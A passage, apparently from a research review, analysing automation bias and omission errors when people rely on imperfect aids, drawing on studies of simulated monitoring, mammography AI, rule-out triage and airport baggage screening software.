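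Students who had seen an early failure kept checking diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, even as their trust recovered. Among the students who received twenty correct diagnoses in a row, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%. Of the 44 students who had seen an early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. That difference is only just significant by an exact test.

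A longer run of correct diagnoses from the aid didn't make students more careless. Among those who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 followed its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that complacency builds steadily over the first two hours. Whether students had seen the aid fail mattered more than how long it had worked well.

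However, these were all commission errors, and each came with an alert that prompted the student to check something. An aid that misses an event gives no prompt. For this reason, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish wrong advice from missing advice as kinds of first failure, and associate complacency with missing advice. Bailey's conclusion that long experience impairs monitoring may therefore be a better guide to omission errors, even though the spacecraft students showed no such effect with wrong diagnoses.

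### When the better aid loses more events

In a 2021 talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the higher it is. He was mainly concerned with how much of a job the automation does, but the comparison also suits reliability. However, it describes only how bad a failure is, and a buyer also needs to know how often the automation fails.

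Suppose one aid misses 10% of events and people overlook 40% of those, so 4% of all events go unanswered (0.10 × 0.40). A better aid misses only 1%, but people have come to depend on it and overlook 70% of what it misses, so 0.7% of all events go unanswered. The omission rate is nearly twice as high with the better aid, but fewer than a fifth as many events go unanswered.

In general, the better aid loses more when

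better aid's omission rate / worse aid's omission rate > worse aid's miss rate / better aid's miss rate

Here the right-hand side is 10, so the omission rate would have to rise from 40% to more than 400%, which is impossible. Even if people stopped checking entirely, they would miss only 1% of events.

A smaller improvement is riskier. With the old aid, 4% of events went unnoticed by both the aid and its users. If the new aid misses 5% of events, more events go unnoticed than before once people overlook more than 80% of its misses. If people overlook 70% of its misses, more events go unnoticed than before when the aid misses over 5.7% of events. If the aid misses less than 4% of events, the total can't be higher than before, even if people overlook every miss.

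So a large improvement in the aid nearly always outweighs a rise in the omission rate, while a modest one may not. This calculation leaves out flagged events that people fail to act on, and assumes that the vendor's miss rate holds in use. If the aid with the 1% miss rate sometimes stopped working without anyone noticing, and missed everything until somebody restarted it, about eight hours of this a week would raise its overall miss rate to 5.7%. With an omission rate of 70%, that would cancel its whole advantage. The intruder described earlier, who knows the software's weaknesses, can cancel the advantage without any breakdown. Because both aids miss this intruder, people would miss the intruder too 70% of the time with the more reliable aid, compared with 40% with the less reliable one.

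### Checking less may be the right decision

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a person with several things to watch should look less often at a source that rarely goes wrong, so a missed event alone doesn't prove complacency.

The earlier model of random looks shows how strong this objection is. Let the cost of one look be 1, and the cost of missing an event be V, measured in looks. The aid misses *a* events an hour, each visible for *d* hours. A person who looks *r* times an hour, and always registers what they see, faces this cost:

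cost per hour = r + V × a × e^(−r × d)

Looking more often raises the left-hand term and lowers the right-hand one. The total is lowest when

omission rate = 1 / (V × a × d)

If V × a × d is less than 1, looking loses more than it gains, and the best policy is never to look. Otherwise, halving the number of events the aid misses doubles the best omission rate. For example, if the best rate is 40% for an aid that misses 10% of events, it is 80% for an aid that misses 5%.

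| Aid misses | Best omission rate | Events lost overall | Looks while an event is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 0.22 |
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0 |

When the aid improves from missing 10% of events to missing 4%, a person who checks the optimal amount still misses the same number of events, so the whole benefit is saved effort. On these assumptions, the person in the earlier example who overlooked 70% of the events missed by the aid with a 1% miss rate was checking too much.

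People in the experiments may not have been checking at the best rate, even though the objection is right about what a missed event proves. Skitka's participants could read a gauge at a glance. Those with an aid looked away from the gauges often enough to miss 41% of the events the aid didn't announce. They tracked the target no better than participants without an aid and reported the same effort, so the experiment detected no benefit from looking at the gauges less.

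The gauge experiment is also hard to explain as good sampling. People who divide their attention well should look more often at software that misses nearly half of the malfunctions than at software that misses an eighth of them, but there was no significant sign that they did. This is weak evidence against perfect sampling because the groups were small.

The result also depends on whose effort and harm the formula includes. The operator makes the effort of each look, while an undetected event may mostly harm other people. If an aid misses one event every ten years and each event is visible for a minute, looking is worthwhile only if missing an event is worse than the effort of about 5.3 million looks. At two seconds per look, that is about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. For many kinds of event, an employer would say that a miss is far worse than that, but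 an operator who has seen nothing happen in ten years may reasonably disagree.

Even if the employer is right, the operator may not be able to look as often as the formula requires. Reducing the omission rate to 10% would take a look about every 26 seconds, all day, for ten years. The model assumes that looking never gets harder and the operator's attention never declines over that time, which is unrealistic. When a miss is that costly, paying for a better aid or a second sensor makes more sense than asking the operator to be more vigilant.

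To tell complacency from sensible checking, an experimenter needs to record when people looked and work out how often they should have. To do that, the experimenter must set the event rate, the aid's miss rate, how long each event stays visible, and what participants lose by looking and by missing an event, perhaps by paying them for their results on all of their tasks. Participants also need to know these figures or have time to learn them, because they can't adjust their checking to a miss rate they can't estimate. Participants who still look less often than the best rate are complacent, but a miss by someone who looks at the best rate is bad luck.

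Manzey and colleagues did part of this by comparing the readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis with the ones the student opened. But they used a complete check as the standard, without allowing for the effort it takes, and they recorded only checks that followed an alert. We would learn more about omission errors from the same comparison when the aid gives no alert.

They also showed why recording what people look at isn't enough. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers immediately stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five couldn't report them correctly, compared with only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake. An experiment on omission errors could similarly stop just after the aid misses an event and ask people what was on the gauge they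 had just looked at.

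## Radiologists and findings the software does not mark

In the gauge experiments, anyone who looked at the right gauge at the right time could see that something was wrong. When software misses a cancer, the only sign of the miss is the X-ray itself, and the cancer may be so faint that a good radiologist would overlook it even without the software. This makes it even more important to compare radiologists who use the software with those who don't.

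### Cancers that early mammography software missed

Early research on this problem used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The marks were only meant to point out areas the reader might have overlooked, and readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at the marks. If every reader had done this and never dismissed a finding from the first reading, the software could have added detections but not removed any.

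Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. A British trial of the software had included only about 16 such cancers, so the researchers assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose them so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. In those 20 cases, it had marked either nothing or only the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial judged the films with the software's marks.

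They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer on average, or about 15.6 of the 30. The software had marked only ten of the cancers correctly, so they must have found at least 5.6 of the 20 it missed, and their omission rate on those 20 was at most 72%. The rate was probably at least 48%, their omission rate for all 30 cancers, since they did worse on the ones the software missed.

The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They then had 19 other readers judge the same films without the software's marks. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had missed.

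Because the researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The earlier trial classed radiologists as its most highly qualified readers, so this imbalance should have favoured the group with the software, which did worse.

A bigger limitation is that readers were used to software that missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it missed 67% in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an aid gets worse without warning, and the effect may be smaller when the aid's performance is stable.

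### Several causes of the same missed cancer

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argued that omission errors have several causes, which words like "over-reliance" and "complacency" obscure. A reader using the software may search the image less thoroughly, dismiss a suspicious spot because the software has not marked it, or start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose image has no marks.

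*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who correctly identified a lung cancer on a chest X-ray, then changed the answer because the software had missed it.

It can be reasonable to treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer. Suppose a reader thinks a faint patch has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless patches like this one. If the software leaves the patch unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to 1.6%. But if it marks only 40% of cancers this faint, the chance falls only to 8.7%, and the reader should hardly change their mind. It is a mistake to apply the software's average performance to a kind of cancer it is bad at finding. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence that readers relied on the software when a cancer was hard to detect,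 even if they did not trust it.

Requiring stronger signs can be reasonable too, because a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. A reader who recalls ten extra women per thousand because of the marks may compensate by no longer recalling ten doubtful cases without marks. If the extra ten include two cancers and the dropped ten include one, the programme finds one more cancer overall but misses one that the reader would have caught without the software.

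These causes call for different remedies.

| What the reader does | Why | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Searches less | A missing mark usually means no cancer | Having the reader study the image before the marks appear |
| Searches less | Checking false marks takes up the time | Fewer false marks, or more time per image |
| Dismisses an unmarked spot | The missing mark counts as evidence against cancer | Recording the first decision, and not letting a missing mark reverse it |
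| Requires stronger signs when there is no mark | The marks already lead to extra recalls | Allowing for more recalls, and reviewing doubtful cases the reader did not recall |

A hospital might require readers to log a provisional decision before seeing the software's marks, so that they search the whole image. Alberdi and colleagues explain how this remedy can fail. Logging takes time, so readers who were searching less because they were rushed may search even less. The requirement also does little about readers who now need stronger signs before they recall a patient. Because they know the marks are coming, they can log "no recall" for a doubtful case and wait to see whether a mark appears.

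### Looking less or deciding differently

Omission errors also occur with current AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service judge 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers missed a median of 29% of those 14 cancers without the AI and 61% with it.

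The eye tracker showed a much smaller change. In images with cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) a second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues interpreted this as reduced search effort that led to undetected cancers. But in the earlier model of random looks, a 6% drop in looking would raise a miss rate of 29% only to about 31%. Readers may have looked much less at the cancer itself, which an average over the whole image would hide. If they did not, most of the extra misses must have come from how they perceived or judged what they looked at.

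The readers' decisions on healthy women also suggest a change in judgement. On normal mammograms where the AI had put a false mark, readers were right 21% of the time without the AI and 39% with it. They were less willing to recall women even when the AI marked something. One explanation is that the AI scored each mark, and a low score may reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI.

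Some of the fall in detection may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall women, which would have affected the cancers the AI missed even if the absence of a mark reassured no one. Every reader also worked without the AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing the images a second time.

Marks can also direct attention usefully. In another eye-tracking study, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them devote more attention to suspicious areas. This helps when the marks are right, but it could work against radiologists when the cancer is somewhere else.

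Taib and colleagues advised vendors to make their AI miss fewer cancers without adding marks, because readings took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. That would take a better AI, since lowering the threshold would add marks. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images, since even experienced radiologists might overlook a change after a software update. Such testing would address the problem in the 2004 experiment, where readers did not know that their aid had got worse.

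### Withdrawing a correct suspicion

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides more direct evidence that AI changes decisions. Three Swedish radiologists judged mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. For each woman, two of them read the images separately and discussed the case if it was suspicious before deciding whether to recall her. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

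With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. The number of healthy women they recalled also fell, from 124 to 53.

After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times but added one only six times. Of the 168 withdrawals, 57 were for women who did have cancer. Mistaken withdrawals were more common when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they were more obvious. The radiologists had already noticed something in these cases, so searching more thoroughly would not have prevented the errors.

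The loss might be smaller in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The large number of cancers in the experiment seems to have made the radiologists unusually willing to recall women. The radiologists who originally screened the same women recalled 61% of those with cancer and only 2% of the healthy ones. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so using the AI may have brought the radiologists in the experiment closer to their normal habits. Even with the AI, they caught more of the cancers than the original screening had.

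### A wrong category compared with a missing mark

Some AI systems rate the whole image instead of marking areas. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

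*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Some of these errors differ from missing an unmarked cancer. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* describes an omission error as diagnosing a mammogram with a cancer as normal, and a commission error as diagnosing a normal mammogram as cancer. This classifies errors by their result, whereas Skitka's definitions depend on what the aid did. By her definitions, a radiologist who accepts an aid's wrong suggestion that a cancer is harmless makes a commission error, because the radiologist followed a wrong prompt, even though the result is a missed cancer.

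When software assigns a wrong category, radiologists who have formed their own view at least have something to disagree with, unlike when it fails to mark a finding. Systems that score every image fall between these two cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' AI gave each woman a score from 0 to 100, and a score near zero is closer to a verdict of "healthy" than to a missing mark.

Radiologists may also worry less about what an AI misses than about what it marks wrongly. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied nine radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging blood vessels, in the brain. The radiologists agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than a false mark, but many assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very few and showed little concern about those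 it might miss. The experiment didn't test that assumption, because it included only correct and false marks.

### Whether the AI's result stays on file

Radiologists may also think about how their decision will look later to an investigator or a jury. If the AI's result stays in the patient's record, a radiologist who dismissed a mark that proves to be cancer will have to explain why. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. When the AI has marked nothing, the record could protect a radiologist who missed a cancer, since the AI missed it too. Keeping the results might therefore encourage both commission and omission errors.

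Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in a pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays four times, deciding whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked without AI the first time. In the other three sessions they received invented AI results, which included eight false positives and four misses. The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the results would stay on file.

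With six radiologists and four misses, each session has only 24 opportunities for an omission error, so a single reading changes the omission rate by about four percentage points. A pilot this small could detect a large effect of the AI's misses on radiologists, but probably not a modest effect of keeping the results on file.

### Correcting an AI first reader

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI does the first reading. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and saw the areas the first reader had marked. The researchers randomly chose whether those marks came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and revealed the source in half of the cases.

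When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the second readers' odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had done the first reading.

The effect came mainly from removing the AI's false marks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists are good at catching what an AI misses. Across AI and human first readings combined, the second readers corrected 49% of the false positives (193 of 394) but only 38% of the missed cancers (20 of 52).

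Overall, the second readers found 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a human did. Excessive distrust of the AI may explain this gap better than omission errors do. The second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks. The AI read first in about 184 readings of women with cancer, so those dismissals would lower sensitivity by about seven percentage points, more than the 5.5-point gap.

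The experiment therefore shows that radiologists question an AI's marks, but it does not show that they search more carefully where the AI has marked nothing. The AI missed only eight cancers, and the second readers always saw the images with someone else's marks, so there is no unaided rate for comparison.

### Images that nobody reads

In all these experiments, a radiologist looked at every image. Some researchers propose rule-out triage, in which software removes the images least likely to show cancer and radiologists read only the rest. If a removed image shows cancer, the miss is a system failure rather than an omission error, because no radiologist saw the image. The same is true when a filter suppresses a security alarm and its video.

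Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, estimated the harm using 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had already read all of the mammograms without the AI. The researchers calculated which ones an AI called Mirai would have removed.

At one threshold, Mirai would have removed 75% of the mammograms, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers and caught the other 141. The table compares this with what might happen if radiologists still read these images but could see that the AI had marked nothing. The middle row is only an illustration because it uses the 61% omission rate from Taib and colleagues, who used a different AI and different cancers.

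| Who reads the 223 mammograms | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Radiologists without the AI's output | 82 (37%) |
| Radiologists who see no mark, if they miss 61% | about 136 (61%) |
| Nobody | 223 (100%) |

On these numbers, leaving the images in the pile without a mark leads to about 54 missed cancers, and removing them leads to 141. Removing them would also spare radiologists 85,220 mammograms, about 600 for each additional cancer missed, and spare some 5,800 healthy women an unnecessary recall.

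Of the mammograms Mirai removed, 99.7% were free of cancer, compared with 99.2% of all the mammograms. A woman whose mammogram Mirai removed still had about a third of the average chance of having cancer.

Radiologists might do better on the remaining images, since they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer. But they had missed only 66 cancers among those images. Even if they caught all 66, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

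A more cautious threshold makes this trade easier. Removing only 36% of the mammograms would miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, but the remaining images include 129 that they had missed. Radiologists would need to catch just under a quarter of those to make up for the loss. Bernstein and colleagues show that missed cancers would not increase overall if radiologists caught 30% of the 129, but they stress that this figure is hypothetical.

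### Cancers that both the AI and the reader miss

In the same data, radiologists missed 17% of all cancers but 37% of those Mirai would have removed. Mirai can't have influenced them, because they never saw its output. If their misses had been unrelated to Mirai's, they would have missed about 38 of the same cancers as Mirai, but they missed 82. Some cancers are hard for both radiologists and software to detect, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram. A researcher who blamed the AI for the difference between 37% and 17% would therefore be wrong.

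Newer systems also miss many of the cancers that people miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The AI found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after the readers found nothing. Both the AI and the readers missed the other three quarters. The readers had again worked without seeing the AI's output.

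Randomised trials show how much cancer a screening programme misses when readers see the software's output. Sánchez describes the largest such trial in the review, MASAI, which included 105,934 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

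This is good evidence that AI support can help a screening programme overall, but it doesn't give the omission rate. With AI support, the programme missed 19.5% of cancers. If readers caught every cancer the AI marked, that total could come from an AI that missed 20% of cancers and readers who overlooked nearly all of those, or equally from an AI that missed 40% and readers who overlooked about half. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check which of the missed cancers the AI had marked. They would also have to run the AI on the ordinary group's mammograms, without showing readers the results, to see how often unaided readers miss the same kinds of cancer.

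## Airport screeners with automatic detection of prohibited items

Airport security screeners, like radiologists, search X-ray images for something that is rarely there. At many airports, a screener has 15 seconds to decide whether a bag can go through or needs a further search. Software may put a red frame around anything that could be an explosive. In most countries, every bag with a frame automatically goes for a search, but in some the screener judges whether the frame is right.

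Screeners have to look at every image, whether or not the software has marked it, so they can't miss a bomb by failing to select a camera or glance at a gauge. They may still look carelessly, fail to recognise the bomb, or decide that an unmarked shape is probably harmless.

### Items that screeners recognise without help

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners in a simulated screening task. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and explosive material on its own. Software marked only the last two, and the researchers compared three versions of it. The first flagged 86% of explosives and raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags. The second flagged 60%, with 5% false alarms. The third imitated software that an airport switches on for a quarter of its bags,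 so it flagged only 21%, also with 5% false alarms.

In CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, Huegli summarised the experiment and reported that screeners found guns and complete bombs easily but had more trouble with knives and explosive material on its own. Training teaches screeners to recognise the parts of a bomb, but explosive material alone gives them much less to recognise. Whether people can catch an item the software misses therefore depends on more than whether it is a weapon or an explosive.

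Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs. These overall rates combine marked and unmarked bombs. They still limit how high the omission rate can have been, but the limit is looser for better software. The weakest software left 79% of the bombs unmarked, so even if screeners missed 21% of all the bombs and all of those were unmarked, they overlooked only 27% of the software's misses (21 / 79). The same calculation gives at most 53% for the software that flagged 60%. It gives no limit for the best software, which left only 14% of the bombs unmarked, because screeners could have missed all of them.

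These limits also don't show how many of the misses the software caused. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, which appears to summarize the same experiment, mentions a group that worked without software. That group's results for the unmarked bombs would provide the comparison.

Screeners probably missed explosive material on its own mainly by dismissing correct alerts, not through omission errors. Those using the best software dismissed about half of its correct alerts for this material. In the miss-rate formula, that makes the right-hand term 0.43 (0.86 × 0.5), while the left-hand term can't exceed 0.14. Screeners therefore missed at least three times as many of these targets by dismissing a correct alert as by overlooking an unmarked target. They seem to have done this because only about 30% of this software's alerts were correct in the experiment,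 and screeners who can't recognise the target themselves have little else to base a decision on.

### Bombs that the software did not mark

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reported separate results for bombs that the software missed. The researchers analysed data from 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb and 32 contained a gun or a knife. One group worked without software. Two other groups, totalling 64 people, used software that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. One of these groups saw the same targets as the group without software, and the other saw harder images. The researchers told the screeners how often the software was right and gave them practice with it.

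Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in the easier images and 82% in the harder ones. Huegli and colleagues concluded that screeners missed most of these bombs because they relied too much on the software.

The omission rates alone don't support that conclusion, because the screeners might have missed the same bombs without software. The paper doesn't give the unaided group's results for the four unmarked bombs, but they can be roughly estimated from its other results. Screeners with the easier images accepted 58% of the correct marks and found 40% of the unmarked bombs, so they found about 54% of all 16 bombs. The unaided group found significantly fewer of the same 16, so it missed more than 46%. If the four unmarked bombs were about as hard to recognise as the other twelve, the unaided group would also have missed more than 46% of those four. The software would then account for less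 than 14 percentage points of the aided screeners' 60% omission rate.

That would be a much smaller effect than the 38 points in Skitka's flight task or the 29 points among the medical students. However, experts placed the marks by hand. If the four bombs they left unmarked were easier to spot than the rest, the software's effect could be larger.

The effect may have been small because screeners still had to search every image for guns and knives, which the software never marked, even when the image had no red frame. On the easier images, people with the software found guns and knives about as well as people without it. The software therefore doesn't seem to have made them search less in general, although they may still have looked less carefully for explosives. Skitka's participants, by contrast, had an aid that covered everything they had to notice on the gauges, so they had more reason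 to look elsewhere when it gave no alert.

If so, extending software to guns and knives would catch more of those items, but it could also give screeners one less reason to search the images the software leaves unmarked.

### Why the harder images led to more misses

The rise from 60% to 82% may have happened because screeners could no longer recognise the bombs, or because they became less willing to reject a bag.

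| Unmarked images | Bombs rejected | Harmless bags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easier images | 40% | 9% |
| Harder images | 18% | 3% |

Screeners with the harder images rejected fewer bags of both kinds. By the signal detection model used earlier, they were only slightly worse at telling bombs from harmless bags (a score of about 1.0, compared with 1.1, where 0 means guessing). If they had been as willing to reject bags as the other group, the model predicts they would have missed about 65% of the unmarked bombs instead of 82%.

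This estimate is rough, since each screener saw only four unmarked bombs and the two groups saw different harmless bags. But it suggests that much of the difference came from how screeners made their decisions, which may also have been true of the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Asking screeners to look harder would do little to change that, but they would catch more bombs if they were asked to reject more doubtful bags, which would also mean more searches.

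The scores are also low in both groups, so these misses may not all have been omission errors. A bomb's shape on an X-ray image counts as available information only if a trained person could recognise it in the time allowed. If, for example, nobody could have recognised 30% of the unmarked bombs on the easier images, those misses would be system failures, and screeners would have overlooked 43% of the remaining bombs, not 60%. A practical way to separate the two kinds of miss is to show the images to trained screeners without the software and see which bombs at least some of them find.

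### Similar software with more recognisable bombs

In a later experiment, the software had the same hit rate, but screeners found the bombs much easier to recognise. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed data from 99 professional screeners. The software marked 48 of 64 bombs (75%) and raised false alarms on 7% of the other images.

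The three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The researchers say that screeners detected most of the bombs the software missed, but they don't give a separate rate. If the worst group missed 10% of all the bombs and the software had marked none of those, the group overlooked 40% of the software's misses, though the true rate could be much lower.

| Experiment | Software's hit rate | Software's false alarm rate | Software's misses that screeners overlooked |
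|---|---|---|---|
| Huegli and colleagues (2020), complete bombs | 21% | 5% | At most 27% |
| Same experiment | 60% | 5% | At most 53% |
| Same experiment | 86% | 20% | Unknown |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022), easier images | 75% | 9% | 60% |
| Same experiment, harder images | 75% | 9% | 82% |
| Huegli and colleagues (2025) | 75% | 7% | At most 40% |

In the last three rows, the software was about equally good, yet the omission rate ranged from at most 40% to 82%, most likely because some bombs were easier for screeners to recognise for themselves. The screeners differed too. Nearly half of those in the 2022 experiment had worked for less than a year, and the 2025 analysis left out seven people with unusually low detection rates. Still, a buyer can't predict how often a screener will catch a bomb just from how often the software misses one.

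The 2025 experiment mainly examined what happens when the software marks a harmless object in a bag that also contains a gun or a knife. The software was designed to detect only explosives, so failing to mark the weapon was not a design fault. For the screener, though, the result is much the same as a miss combined with a false alarm, which the medical students faced when the prescribing software warned them about the wrong drug.

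The researchers randomly assigned screeners to software whose false alarms fell only on bags without a prohibited item, only on bags with a gun or a knife, or equally on both. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when some of the false alarms fell on bags with knives. The difference was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise.

Distraction by the mark is a natural explanation that doesn't fully fit the results. One group had false alarms only on bags with weapons, while another had them on both harmless bags and bags with weapons. The second group saw misleading marks in half as many bags with knives, yet found no more of the knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the first group learned that a wrong mark meant something else was in the bag, so they kept searching. Screeners at a real checkpoint could not learn this, because nearly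 all false alarms there fall on harmless bags.

### Marking the item or only the bag

Software can draw a frame around the suspicious item (a direct cue) or the whole bag (an indirect cue). An indirect cue leaves the screener to search the image, so it might reduce the harm from a mark in the wrong place. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) compared direct cues, indirect cues and a system that let people choose between levels of support. Automated support helped the untrained participants find guns and knives.

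Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students in a second experiment (*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*). They gave half of each group software that was right 75% of the time. Participants could switch between direct cues, indirect cues and no support at any time. Half of the images contained a gun or a knife.

The software significantly improved the students' detection but not the screeners'. The screeners seem to have needed little help with items as familiar as guns and knives, which suggests that they would also catch many that software missed. The experiment couldn't test this, because the software never reported a bag containing a weapon as clear. All of its errors were false alarms or marks in the wrong place.

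This also changes the meaning of the results on reliance. When the software reported no target, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. Since the software was always right in these cases, the screeners' greater reliance made them more accurate. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommended studying what happens when the software misses an item.

Trust ratings also had no significant relationship with reliance in this experiment or the 2022 one, though both samples were small. Asking screeners how much they trust the software may therefore not identify those most likely to make omission errors.

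Neither kind of cue directly addresses omission errors. When the software misses a prohibited item, it draws no frame around the item or the bag, so the screener sees the same image with either kind of cue.

### Sending every marked bag for a search

Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every bag with an explosives alert for a further search, while still inspecting all the images themselves. This would stop screeners from dismissing correct alerts. The table shows what the 2022 results would have been under this rule, assuming that a search always finds the bomb.

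| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found when screeners judge the alerts | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found when every alert leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Bombs found if screeners also stop looking for unmarked bombs | 75% | 75% |

The last row matters because the rule might change how screeners see their job. If they no longer judge the alerts, they may have more time for unmarked bags, or they may come to see explosives as the software's responsibility. Even if they stopped looking for bombs, more bombs would be found than when they judged the alerts. But every bomb that got through would be one the software had missed, so the omission rate would matter more.

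Searching every marked bag would also add about 30 searches among 336 harmless bags, because screeners with the easier images dismissed 87% of the software's 34 false alarms. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without more staff, but this software marked about twice that share. Newer scanners may have fewer false alarms, though that expectation comes from airports and manufacturers.

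In 2022, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* reported on commercial software that also detects other prohibited items. It suggested that airports might eventually clear some bags without anyone looking at them. A missed item in such a bag would be a system failure, as with mammograms that no radiologist reads. The harm would depend on how many of the missed items a screener would have recognised.

The experiments can't settle this for current AI, because experts chose which bombs the software would miss in the 2022 and 2025 studies, and real software may miss different ones. If real software tends to miss bombs that people also find hard to detect, as AI and radiologists often miss the same cancers, screeners will catch fewer of its misses than the experiments suggest. But according to CASRA, explosives software misses some bombs that people can find by looking at the image.

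Airports already project stored images of prohibited items onto the X-ray images of real bags. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of images containing a prohibited item to about 2–4%. To measure how the software affects screeners' detection of items it misses, an airport could leave some projected items unmarked and show the same ones to screeners working without the software. With one test image per screener, about 200 screeners in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 46% and 60%.

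## Alarm station operators behind a machine-learning filter

An alarm station operator at a nuclear site usually looks at a stretch of fence because a sensor there has raised an alarm, whereas airport screeners look at every bag, even when the software marks nothing. Software that hides an alarm therefore also removes the operator's reason to look. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, proposed such software in 2018 and have since helped develop a different system for screening out nuisance alarms.

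### What the operator does

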